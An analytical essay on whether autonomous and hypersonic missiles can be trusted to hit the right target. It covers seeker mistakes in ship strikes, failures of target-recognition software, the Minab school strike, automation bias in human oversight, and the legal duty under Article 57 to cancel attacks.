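Sandia's Autonomy for Hypersonics programme gives people a role that fits these timescales fairly well. According to Lacy, its aims include faster mission planning and vehicles that can adapt in flight to a new or moved target, unexpected flight conditions or new defences. Sandia's announcement, as quoted in Defense News' *Is autonomy the next frontier for hypersonic vehicles?*, describes software that would produce a flight plan in minutes "for human review and approval" and a vehicle that would correct its course in milliseconds. A person monitoring the flight could regain control at any time by turning off the course-correcting function.

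It isn't clear what that person would then control. Nobody can steer the missile by hand, so presumably it would return to the last plan a human had approved. That is a sensible fallback for a fixed target, and it would protect against software that had started to make bad corrections. If the target was moving, the missile would go to where it used to be, which might now be empty sea or a spot where a second ship has just arrived. Cancelling the attack would take a separate command from switching off the correction.

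Defense News questioned whether human control could last at hypersonic speeds. If the software proposes the actions a controller is likely to want, controllers may get used to accepting them. A more basic problem is that the plasma sheath around the missile may block the human monitor's signal during the fastest part of the flight.

### What real flights have shown

Measuring how far a missile missed requires knowing both its impact point and its aim point. After a strike, outsiders can often find the crater but rarely know the aim point. Governments know both for their own weapons but seldom publish them, so most public claims about hypersonic accuracy come from people with a stake in how accurate the weapons appear.

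Pentagon officials have said that hypersonic weapons could attack important targets quickly and "with improved accuracy", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In October 2020 the Secretary of the Army, Ryan McCarthy, told an army conference that hypersonic missiles were hitting within 6 inches (15 centimetres) of their targets. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of flights and the method of measurement, and the missile is several times wider than that. If the figure is roughly right, it shows excellent navigation to a known, fixed point on a test range.

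McCarthy spoke before the first test of the complete missile that the Army and Navy now share. That test failed in June 2022. The Congressional Research Service reports that failed preflight checks prevented flights planned for March and September 2023, and that full tests succeeded in June 2024, December 2024 and April 2025. Three successes in a row are encouraging, but at the 95% confidence level they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

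In January 2025, after two of those three successes, the Pentagon's testing office reported that "insufficient data are available" to judge how effective or lethal either service's version was. It also wanted more capacity on overland test ranges, including instruments to record what happens in the target area. Terminal accuracy is difficult to measure without those instruments.

Even less is public about the Air Force's ARRW, a glider launched from a bomber. Some of its early tests failed and others succeeded, and the Air Force declined to discuss the result of one test in 2023 or of the final one in March 2024. The Air Force still asked for $387.1 million to buy the missile in fiscal year 2026. It may have good secret reasons for wanting the missile, but outsiders can't tell from this whether ARRW hits its targets.

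In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* reported that US military officials had asked to send Dark Eagle, the Army's version of the shared missile, to the Middle East for possible use against Iran. The request shows that they wanted the weapon, but it provides no new test data.

Russia has fired fast missiles in war, which should be more revealing. Of the three mentioned most often, only one is clearly a hypersonic weapon in the strict sense. Kinzhal is a manoeuvrable, air-launched ballistic missile derived from the ground-launched Iskander. Russian media credit it with Mach 10 and the ability to hit ships as well as land targets. The Congressional Research Service notes that US intelligence agencies have not publicly verified claims about its performance and that a number of analysts doubt them. Ukraine has claimed since May 2023 to have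 shot Kinzhals down. An interception lowers the missile's hit rate but doesn't show where the missile would have landed.

Zircon is a true hypersonic cruise missile, with a reported speed of Mach 6 to 8. Ukraine says Russia first used it in the war in February 2024. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies lists it as an anti-ship missile, but its known use in Ukraine has been against targets on land, so even a perfect record there would show little about whether it can find a moving ship. Russia also announced launch training with Zircon and Kinzhal during its Zapad exercise in September 2025, but the announcement does not establish what the missiles hit.

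Oreshnik, which Russia first fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, is a ballistic missile that releases several warheads. They fall at hypersonic speed, as the warheads of long-range ballistic missiles have done since the 1950s. Ukrainian officials said the warheads in the first strike contained no explosives. Estimating the missile's accuracy from the impacts would require knowing how far apart Russia meant the warheads to land, and without explosives the damage was a poor guide to what a precise strike would have achieved.

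The strongest claims about hitting moving targets come from China. In 2020 Wang Xiangsui, a retired Chinese colonel, said that two anti-ship ballistic missiles launched from different provinces had hit a moving ship near the Paracel Islands. If true, that would be the best evidence so far that a very fast weapon can home on a ship, because both missiles would have had to find it. But Wang was making a political point about deterring American aircraft carriers, and no independent confirmation appears to be public. The test would also have been easier than combat, because a ship prepared as a target doesn't jam the missile's radar or hide among other ships.

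More recent evidence covers which missiles exist. The Congressional Research Service cites the Pentagon's 2025 report that China has developed a bomber-launched version of the YJ-21 anti-ship missile, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute counts at least four hypersonic anti-ship missiles in the Beijing parade of September 2025. A parade doesn't reveal how a missile is guided, and the institute notes that very little may be known about how the air-launched YJ-21 is guided, including how it finds its target.

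The United States has been slower to develop hypersonic missiles for use against ships. The Navy cancelled HALO, which was meant to strike vessels as large as aircraft carriers, mainly because of its cost, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional report examines hypersonic weapons development and strategic implications*. A seeker that works at hypersonic speed is unlikely to be cheap, but cancelling the missile over cost doesn't prove that the seeker was impossible to build.

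### A seeker for every speed

The American company OKSI claims to have such a seeker. According to the Polish technology site Chip.pl, it presented a family of seekers in 2026 for missiles and guided munitions flying at subsonic to hypersonic speeds. They combine cameras and infrared sensors with an onboard computer that detects, recognises and follows fixed or moving targets. They can lock on after launch and need no radio contact before impact. An aircraft could fire several of these weapons at different targets in quick succession because it wouldn't have to hold a laser on each target.

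All of this is familiar from slower weapons, so the claim that most needs evidence is that it works at hypersonic speed. A camera and an infrared sensor both have to see through the hot window and the glowing air in front of it, and cloud can hide the target from either. Chip.pl gives no miss distance, hit rate or top speed from a test. OKSI's *Elevate Your Precision*, an advertisement for its seekers and terminal guidance software, describes them as passive, meaning that they emit no signal of their own, and as "engineered to surpass any solution on the market". A passive seeker avoids the power problem that limits a small radar, but it does not directly measure the distance to the target. OKSI's claim of superiority may be justified for a subsonic drone and still be untested at Mach 5.

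The China Aerospace Studies Institute warned in August 2026 against assuming that published research is being used in real weapons. Its study examines a 2022 proposal from the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics for a neural network that would help a glider avoid interceptors. The institute doubts that the Chinese military has installed anything of the kind in its DF-17 or DF-27 missiles. Fitting such software into a working weapon is difficult, neural networks are not always reliable, and state newspapers may exaggerate what the missiles can do.

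The study offers general reasoning rather than test results, and evading an interceptor is a different task from hitting a target. Still, the doubts it raises should apply at least as strongly to homing, which needs a working seeker as well as the software. They also apply to the American simulations, since the Arizona papers model the vehicle mathematically and include no flights.

Gaudet and Furfaro have one result that points the other way. They trained a version of their network without any changes of target, then tested it on flights in which the target seemed to jump to a new place. It did as well as before. That is reassuring about the steering, since a guidance program of this kind mainly responds to the target's direction and can follow it to a new position in much the same way. But the simulation supplied the new target's position, and the experiment didn't test whether a real seeker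 could extract it from an unfamiliar radar or infrared picture.

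## Why do accurate missiles hit the wrong target?

A real seeker has to pick out the target from everything else it detects. If it picks the wrong object, good steering takes the missile to that object. This is the main technical objection to the accuracy claims.

Better steering makes a missile more likely to hit whatever its seeker has picked, even if that is the wrong object. Suppose the seeker picks the right object 80% of the time and the missile hits the picked object 90% of the time. It then hits the right object in 72% of flights (0.80 × 0.90), a wrong one in 18% and nothing in 10%. Improving the steering from 90% to 99% raises hits on the right object to about 79%, but also raises hits on wrong objects to about 20%. Improving the seeker's choice from 80% to 90% instead, with the steering still at 90%, raises hits on the right object to 81% and cuts hits on wrong objects to 9%.

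### Three ships

Anti-ship missiles provide the clearest cases, because many of them use radar to find their target only after launch.

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships that included two aircraft carriers. The missiles hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship the British government had requisitioned to carry helicopters and supplies, and twelve people died. A defence minister, Peter Blaker, told Parliament in a written answer the following April that the missiles had "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the container ship, which was at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). The British ships had fired chaff, clouds of reflective strips that produce false radar echoes.

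*Atlantic Conveyor*, a reconstruction on a private website, describes the missiles passing behind the frigate HMS Ambuscade, ceasing to track a false target and searching again. By then the carrier HMS Hermes was coming out of her chaff bow-on, while the container ship was turning and almost side-on, so the container ship would have looked larger. This is an inference from the ships' movements, but it fits the minister's answer.

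The chaff may well have saved a warship, but a decoy doesn't destroy a missile, and an Exocet that has lost one target can lock on to another. The Argentine pilots had seen the ships only as radar echoes and had no link to the missiles after firing, so they couldn't have corrected the choice. They might not have wanted to, since the British lost most of their heavy-lift helicopters with the ship that was hit. It was the wrong target only because the pilots had hoped to hit a carrier.

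On 12 December 1988, a US Navy F/A-18 fired a Harpoon missile at a hulk off Hawaii during an exercise. The Navy said the missile's guidance system locked on to the Indian merchant ship *Jagvivek* instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The missile carried no explosive, but it killed a crewman.

The Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean to merchant ships, so the hulk should have been the only large object in the area. In the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the Navy blamed the freighter for being there and causing the missile to be "diverted", though the ship had done nothing except reflect radar waves. Her captain replied that he was following a course the Navy had given him, and that 40 minutes before the impact he had heard that he was out of the danger area. If he was right, someone ashore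 made the decisive mistake. Operators generally can't recall a Harpoon after launch, so the mistake had to be caught before the pilot fired, by checking the range again.

The third case is less certain. On 10 May 2020, the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* fired a Noor anti-ship missile during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman. The missile hit the support ship *Konarak*, which had just released the practice target and was still close to it, killing 19 sailors and injuring 15. Overt Defense's *19 Killed in Iranian Naval Friendly Fire Incident* (2020) reports that the missile locked on to the ship instead of the target. Dahlgren's *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* (2020) attributes the news of the accidental strike to Iran's navy.

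The seeker's behaviour is harder to confirm. The navy asked people not to speculate until it had investigated, according to RFE/RL (2020), and no official finding about the seeker appears to be public. Defense Mirror's *Iranian Vessel Exploded Due to Failed Mine laying Not Hit by Missile* reports two rival explanations. An unnamed Iranian military source said that one of the *Konarak*'s own mines had exploded, while a website linked to the army suggested that the missile's homing device had failed or that an enemy had interfered with it. The damage to the ship's upper works fits a missile better than a mine. A wrong lock is the simplest explanation, since a seeker that homes in on strong echoes could easily lock onto a 47-metre ship instead of a practice target. It isn't publicly known whether the *Jamaran*'s crew could have turned the missile away in flight, but they could have waited for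 the *Konarak* to leave before firing.

Each of these missiles steered accurately and hit a ship, so its miss distance from the object its seeker had chosen would be very small. The setting was also about as easy as possible, because the open sea has few objects on it, and in the two exercises the attackers knew exactly what they were shooting at and roughly where it was.

Supporters of automatic guidance can also cite these three accidents as a reason to put more intelligence into the missile. Seekers of this type mostly work with the strength and position of radar echoes, and have little or no ability to tell a freighter from a hulk. Software that recognised ships by their shape might have spared the *Jagvivek*.

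### How recognition software fails

Automatic target recognition software classifies objects using data from the missile's seeker. In most modern versions, engineers train a neural network on many labelled pictures of objects such as tanks, trucks and missile launchers. The network then scores each new picture for every category, and the software declares a target if the score for the intended target's category is high enough.

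The patterns the network learns from its training pictures may not hold in other conditions. A launcher photographed from the side in summer looks different from the same launcher seen from above in snow, or half hidden under trees. Recognizing a target from a missile is harder still, because the view is often steep, brief and blurred, and engineers may have few pictures of an enemy's newest equipment from any angle.

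The enemy also has a strong incentive to make conditions unfamiliar. Armies have used dummy tanks and camouflage nets for about a century, mainly to fool people. A decoy that fools a person may not fool the network, and vice versa, because the network may rely on features that no human would notice. Its designers often don't know exactly which features those are, so they have trouble predicting which disguises will work.

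These problems would matter less if the software's scores reliably showed when it was likely to be wrong, as they are meant to. A well-calibrated system correctly identifies about 90% of the pictures to which it gives a score of 90%. But neural networks are often overconfident, especially with unfamiliar pictures, partly because many of them divide 100% among the categories on their list. If the list contains only tanks, trucks and launchers, a network shown a school bus has to divide the score among those three, and "truck" might get nearly all of it.

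The US Air Force ran into this problem in a test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, reports that an experimental recognition program did well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile under ideal conditions. When the sensor and viewing angle changed, the program was right about 25% of the time but still reported about 90% confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

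Requiring a minimum confidence score before a weapon can attack would have done very little to prevent this program's errors. If most of its scores were near 90%, nearly all of its answers would have passed a threshold of, say, 85%, and about three-quarters of those answers would have been wrong.

The test is limited evidence because the program was experimental, the published account gives no number of trials, and the sensors were not in the nose of a missile. The program scored 25% in a test after the sensor and angle were changed. Military Times wrote in 2026 that it had scored this "in real conditions", which wrongly suggests a failure in the field. The test result is less serious than that, but it is still worrying because a change of sensor and angle is mild compared with what an enemy would try.

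Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2021, and a system built today would probably do better on the same pictures. People outside the armed forces and the companies that make seekers don't know how much better a seeker would do against real targets. Those forces and companies rarely publish recognition rates, and no comparable result from 2025 or 2026 for a weapon in service appears to be public.

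Ukrainian drone manufacturers provide some indirect evidence. Every company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. One of them, Aero Center, said it does so to protect civilians. These companies would gain from advertising a drone that could safely find its own targets, but they chose not to, although companies also like to sound responsible.

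### One target among fifty

Even when software works as advertised, about half of the objects it identifies as targets can be the wrong ones. Suppose a missile searches an area containing one target and 49 other objects. The software recognises the target 95% of the time and mistakes each of the other objects for it 2% of the time. On average, each search will then produce about one false identification and one correct one.

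On average, the software declares 0.95 real targets per search. It also examines 49 other objects, and produces:

49 × 0.02 = 0.98 false alarms

The share of declared targets that are real is therefore:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.98) = 49%

The software rarely misidentifies an object, but there are 49 objects it could mistake for the target and only one real target. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

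A missile can attack only one object. If it chooses at random among the objects the software has declared, it attacks the real target in about 60% of flights, far below the 95% in the brochure. It attacks a wrong object in about 38%, and in the remaining 2% the software declares nothing.

| Situation | Real targets declared | False alarms | Share of declared targets that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
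| 1 target among 50 objects | 0.95 | 0.98 | 49% |
| The same, with perfect detection | 1.00 | 0.98 | 51% |
| The same, with false alarms at 0.2% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 1 target among 5 objects | 0.95 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1 target, 3 good decoys, 46 other objects | 0.95 | 2.42 | 28% |
| 50 objects, but the target has left | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

Perfect detection hardly helps, because missed targets were not the main problem. Cutting false alarms tenfold or searching a smaller area helps a great deal. Decoys add many false alarms if they work. The fifth row assumes that each decoy fools the software half the time, and three of them add more false alarms than the 46 ordinary objects do.

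The last row may be the most worrying for a weapon that flies for a long time, because the target may have driven away before it arrives. In that case, any object the software declares a target is a mistake, and there is a 64% chance that it declares at least one. The missile can then hit that object very precisely.

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each object has an independent 2% chance of being misidentified. Real mistakes come in groups. If the software confuses one model of civilian truck with a launcher, it may confuse every truck of that model, so the same missile could be almost perfect on one road and useless on another where those trucks are common.

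### Do people do any better?

Defenders of automatic recognition can reasonably reply that nobody has to send a missile to search among 50 objects. A commander who knows the type of target and its approximate position can set a small search area, tell the software to ignore anything of the wrong size, and get results close to those in the table's fourth row. Many attacks are like this. But the commander is assuming that the area contains few objects, and the *Jagvivek* shows why somebody has to check that shortly before launch.

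Another reply is that people also make terrible mistakes when identifying targets. In July 1988, five months before the *Jagvivek* accident, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after American personnel misidentified a man whose car they had watched for hours. The base-rate arithmetic applies to human observers too, since a city contains thousands of cars and at most a few carry bombs.

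These cases show that human recognition is fallible, but not that software is better. A fair comparison would give people and software the same pictures and the same time to decide, and would include many objects that aren't targets. Software would probably be faster and better at recognizing familiar types of vehicle. People are likely to do better in unfamiliar situations, because a person who sees children near a supposed launcher knows that this matters even if their training didn't cover it.

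An army can also put the same software in a thousand missiles, which will then all make the same mistake in the same conditions. Ten gunners, by contrast, will not usually choose the same wrong truck unless they have all been given the same wrong information.

### The school in Minab

Sometimes the mistake is already in the target list, before any person or automatic system tries to recognize the target. This happened when the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was bombed in 1999. A much deadlier case occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, when Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab.

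The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the American side. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who said two missiles struck the school building and its grounds. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Just Security, a law and policy website, counts three missiles and at least 165 dead.

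The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US intelligence still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. By 2017, builders had walled the school off from the base and given it separate entrances. A satellite picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. One American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

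In findings published in September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission ruled out both a stray missile and spillover from an attack on the nearby compound. The missiles were therefore accurate in terms of miss distance.

The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it properly. The Pentagon officials attributed the mistake more to the outdated classification. Both explanations could be true, since anyone who believed the site was a "Revolutionary Guard facility" would find a report of a commander there plausible.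 The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The US State Department rejected the mission's findings. The Pentagon's own report could settle some of the dispute, but officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

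Neither account suggests a fault in terminal guidance. A land-attack Tomahawk flies to coordinates and cannot detect a playground there, so a more accurate missile would still have hit the school.

Software did play a part in the mistake, at an earlier stage. US planners used Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 data sources and helps commanders choose targets. It cut some of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. According to the officials, some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

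People also missed chances to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report, based on three sources, that senior officials had ignored warnings about outdated target intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the school. The officials weren't sure a review would have caught the error, but it would at least have had a fair chance, because the school's walls and football pitch were visible from space.

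Errors of this kind do more harm when strikes come quickly. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 1% of the entries on a list that long are wrong, accurate missiles will strike ten wrong places in a day.

### Checking the list by machine

Automatic checks might help more in choosing targets than in terminal guidance. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. One person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. That claim is encouraging but impossible to verify.

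False alarms are much less harmful at this stage. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and a program flags 90% of the wrong entries and 5% of the correct ones. It will flag about 59 entries, of which only 9 are wrong. This would be disastrous for choosing what to attack, but it is excellent for choosing what to recheck. Analysts would find nine of the ten errors by rechecking 59 entries instead of 1,000, though they would still miss the tenth.

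This only works if the analysts have time to look and permission to remove a target. In the Minab case, someone had noticed seven years before the strike that the site had changed.

### Crowded roads and lonely bridges

The wrong-target objection is strongest for weapons that lock on after launch among many similar objects, such as in a busy shipping lane or on a road carrying both army and civilian trucks. It also gets stronger if the target can move away during the flight, the enemy uses decoys, or a mistake could hit something as sensitive as nuclear forces. A claim of high accuracy for such a weapon means little unless the manufacturer says how often the weapon picks the wrong object and how many other objects were present in the tests.

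The objection is much weaker for most of the machine-guided drones in Ukraine, because the pilot does most of the target recognition before the software takes over, and the software doesn't have to search for one. If the pilot marks the wrong vehicle, the software will still follow it.

The objection barely applies to an isolated fixed target, such as a bridge in open country. The missile can fly to coordinates without recognising anything, and if it does use a seeker, there is little else nearby that it could mistake for the target. The remaining risk is that the coordinates or the description are wrong. Planners can reduce that risk because a bridge will still be there next week and they usually have time to check it again, although they also had years to check the school in Minab.

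## What is lost when no human can confirm or stop the strike, and does the law require one?

Planners can recheck a target until launch. After that, only someone with a link to the missile can act on new information, and many self-guided weapons have no such link.

The British Brimstone missile shows what a person can contribute to a weapon that steers itself. The Royal Air Force introduced it in 2005 to destroy columns of tanks. After launch, its radar seeker searches for armoured vehicles and selects one, so the crew can turn away. But in Afghanistan the rules of engagement required crews to identify the particular target they were attacking. From 2008 the air force had a version with a second mode, in which the missile homes in on a laser spot that the crew or a soldier on the ground keeps on the target.

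Laser guidance lets a crew choose one pickup truck on a road with several, and divert the missile after launch. If children appear beside the truck, the person aiming the laser can move the spot to an empty field, and the missile will follow it if enough time is left.

### Waving a missile off

Missiles with a television link offer the same option. Some missiles in Israel's Spike family send their camera picture back by fibre or radio, and the operator can shift the aim point or steer the missile away. During its Gaza campaigns of 2008–09 and 2014, the Israeli military released footage of strikes it said crews had diverted or called off because civilians were too close. The footage is good evidence that a late diversion is possible, but it does not show how often crews made one, because the military chose which recordings to publish.

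The public evidence that a Tomahawk can be redirected in flight comes from tests. In January 2015, a US destroyer launched one off California, and it changed course towards a moving ship after receiving new positions from a surveillance aircraft. There appears to be no public record of a Tomahawk being redirected in combat.

Having a link and a picture doesn't guarantee enough time. On 12 April 1999, an American airman was guiding a television-guided bomb onto a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia when a passenger train came into view. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the airman had less than a second left. Suppose the bomb could turn at 2 g and the airman took a quarter of a second to react. With one second to go, he could have moved the impact point by:

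½ × 19.6 × 0.75² ≈ 5.5 m

That wouldn't have saved the train. At least ten people died in the attack. NATO later acknowledged that the cockpit video it had shown journalists ran at about three times real speed, so the airman may have had somewhat more time than viewers thought.

Timing was also a problem in the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. CNN reported that the CIA warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile struck. To prevent the hit, the warning would have had to reach the person guiding the missile while the missile was still far enough away to be steered off target.

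A missile can sometimes abort a strike without human input. The Anglo-French Storm Shadow cruise missile has no link to an operator. Near the target, it compares the scene ahead with a stored picture. If it can't find a match and a miss might harm civilians, it can fly to a crash site that planners chose beforehand. This reduces the danger from poor recognition, but it wouldn't prevent a strike on a school whose outline matches the stored picture.

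### The price of a link

An enemy can break the link between a missile and its operator by jamming it. With the right receivers, the enemy may also be able to locate the operator's transmitter or detect the missile as it sends back video. Engineers can make the signals short and narrow, but then the operator sees less.

They also have to decide what the weapon does when the link fails. A jammer can remove the human check if the weapon carries on, or defeat the attack if it aborts. Suppose an army launches 100 weapons, ten of them heading for the wrong object, and each hits the object it is heading for unless someone stops it. The link works 60% of the time. When it works, the operator stops 60% of the wrong attacks and mistakenly stops 5% of the right ones.

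| Arrangement | Right targets hit | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|
| No person after launch | 90 | 10 |
| Person, and the weapon continues if the link fails | 87.3 | 6.4 |
| Person, and the weapon aborts if the link fails | 51.3 | 2.4 |

With the second arrangement, the army loses few good strikes and avoids about a third of the bad ones. The third arrangement is much safer per launch but wastes many weapons. To get 90 right hits, an army would need about 175 launches and would hit about four wrong targets. That is still fewer than ten, but a commander who is short of missiles might not accept the extra launches.

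Operators are scarce too. A crew member who is holding a laser on one target can't guide a second missile elsewhere. Redirecting missiles takes less attention than steering them, so one person can supervise several. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel reassigned simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. Each participant handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and their performance and grasp of the situation were significantly worse at 16.

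The participants worked with missiles that flew themselves and needed only occasional decisions. Watching 12 camera feeds for a child near a truck would be much harder, so one person could probably confirm strikes for fewer than 12 missiles. Even at 12 missiles per person, a salvo of 100 would need at least nine people, all with working links.

### Approval by habit

The operator in the table stopped 60% of the wrong attacks. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automatic aid too much, suggest the real figure could be lower.

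In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. The instruments were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that usually gave correct prompts. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, the students followed it 65% of the time.

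If a weapons operator behaved like that and stopped only 35% of the wrong attacks, wrong hits would rise from 6.4 to 7.9 in the second row of the table and from 2.4 to 3.9 in the third. Most of the benefit in the third row comes from aborting when the link fails, which requires no human judgement.

The students had little at stake in the laboratory, and their task of watching fuel gauges differs from a missile operator's. But the same researchers found similar behaviour in professional airline pilots in a simulator, where nearly all who received a false warning of an engine fire shut down the engine. Training and consequences don't seem to remove the problem.

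A larger experiment suggests that people's trust in software depends on how much they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or from software. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust the software. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew more. An operator can therefore approve a bad strike by trusting the software too much, or cancel a good one by trusting it too little.

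For a military example, many writers cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Chierici, in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity*, an essay on the ethics of AI in air power, uses it to illustrate how automation shapes perception. According to the Navy's own investigation, however, the ship's system correctly showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. The case is a poor example of automation bias because the crew would have done better to trust the system.

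The American Patriot air-defence system in 2003 is a closer comparison. Its software classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, the crew fired, and two airmen died. The crew had the authority to hold fire but little time or independent information. Someone asked to confirm a missile's choice of target in its last few seconds is in the same position.

Chierici also describes a US Air Force wargame with a better result. Officers with an AI aid produced three times as many workable solutions as those using traditional methods, and the service said errors were "on par with human error". But these officers were planning operations, and the aid gave them several options to compare. A person who must answer yes or no before a countdown ends has fewer options and less time to consider them.

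An armed force can make operators less likely to approve strikes out of habit by giving them information that the missile doesn't have, such as a view from another aircraft. It can also insert test cases with known answers and measure how often operators get them right. Without such checks, pressing a "confirm" button is not evidence that the operator assessed the target.

### Setting the limits before launch

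Many officers would reply that the better time for human control is before launch. Planners have more time and information than an operator with ten seconds and a blurred picture, and they can ask a lawyer. They can restrict the weapon to a certain area, period and type of target. In 2005, for example, crews could set the original Brimstone to start searching only after it reached a given point and to destroy itself if it found nothing.

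Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a Swedish test in January 2026, in which BAE Systems Bofors flew a drone with recognition software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. People set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive, completing the mission in less than 320 seconds. It could do all this without communications. According to the headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

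The test supports the claim that a drone can choose a target within limits set by people and then attack it. The public account doesn't establish how reliably it can do so, because it rests on the company's own video and a news report and doesn't give the number of attempts. Although the test was a demonstration of control before launch, the organisers also kept a pilot ready to take over during the flight.

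The main weakness of advance limits is that they age. Suppose important changes at a target, such as a family arriving or a unit leaving, happen at random at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that at least one occurs in the t hours after the last human look is:

P = 1 − e^(−r × t)

| Time since a person last looked | Quiet place, one change in 10 hours | Busy road, one change in 10 minutes |
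|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| 320 seconds, the length of the Swedish mission | 0.9% | 41% |
| 2 hours, a long cruise missile flight | 18% | nearly 100% |

Control before launch works well for a short mission in the quiet place, and hardly at all on the busy road. The rates are invented, but the columns would still differ even if the rates changed by a fairly large amount. A commander therefore can't judge the Swedish arrangement without knowing where the drone will fly.

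The drone's camera films the scene throughout the mission, while a person at base may not be able to see it the whole time. But software will respond to a change only if its designers anticipated it, and tests on a range don't include scenes such as a yellow civilian excavator parked next to an armoured engineering vehicle, with people eating lunch beside it.

### The duty to cancel

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods with a view to avoiding, or at least minimising, harm to civilians. Under paragraph 2(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the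 military advantage.

The paragraph doesn't mention missiles, links or abort buttons. Lawyers read it in two ways when nobody can stop the weapon.

On the narrower reading, the duty falls only on people who are able to carry it out. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that paragraph 2(b) extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. On this reading, a gunner who learns that an attack should be cancelled when the shell is already in the air breaks no rule by failing to stop it. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, similarly requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack, according to the Red Cross's study. Armies have fired projectiles they could not stop for as long as there have been laws of war, and it would be strange if Article 57 had banned them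 all without anyone saying so.

On the wider reading, a duty to cancel an attack has little effect if the attacker may remove every way of cancelling it. People must therefore remain able to notice a change in circumstances and act on it, or use the weapon only where no important change is likely before impact. A missile that takes 20 seconds to reach an isolated tank would easily meet this requirement, but a weapon that searches a town for an hour probably would not.

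The narrower reading fits the wording and past practice better, but it could let an armed force reduce its legal exposure by buying weapons that its people can't stop. After the first bomb at Grdelica, the airman guided a second one at the bridge, and it also struck the train. He had a link and a picture, so lawyers could ask whether he should have called off that attack. A committee reviewing the bombing campaign for the UN tribunal on the former Yugoslavia was divided over whether he had been reckless, but it agreed not to recommend an investigation. If he had fired a missile with no link, paragraph 2(b) would hardly have applied to him after launch.

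The duty to choose suitable weapons partly closes this gap. If a commander has one missile with a link and one without, either would do the job, and civilians might enter the area during the flight, Article 57 gives a strong reason to use the linked one. But the argument depends on what is feasible, so heavy jamming or a shortage of linked missiles would weaken it.

The law therefore doesn't require that a person be able to stop every strike, but it requires more care before launch when nobody can. That care should increase with the length of the flight and the number of civilians nearby. Not every state is bound by Additional Protocol I itself. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and Turkey reminded the Geneva talks in 2026 that it isn't a party, according to a United Nations transcript.

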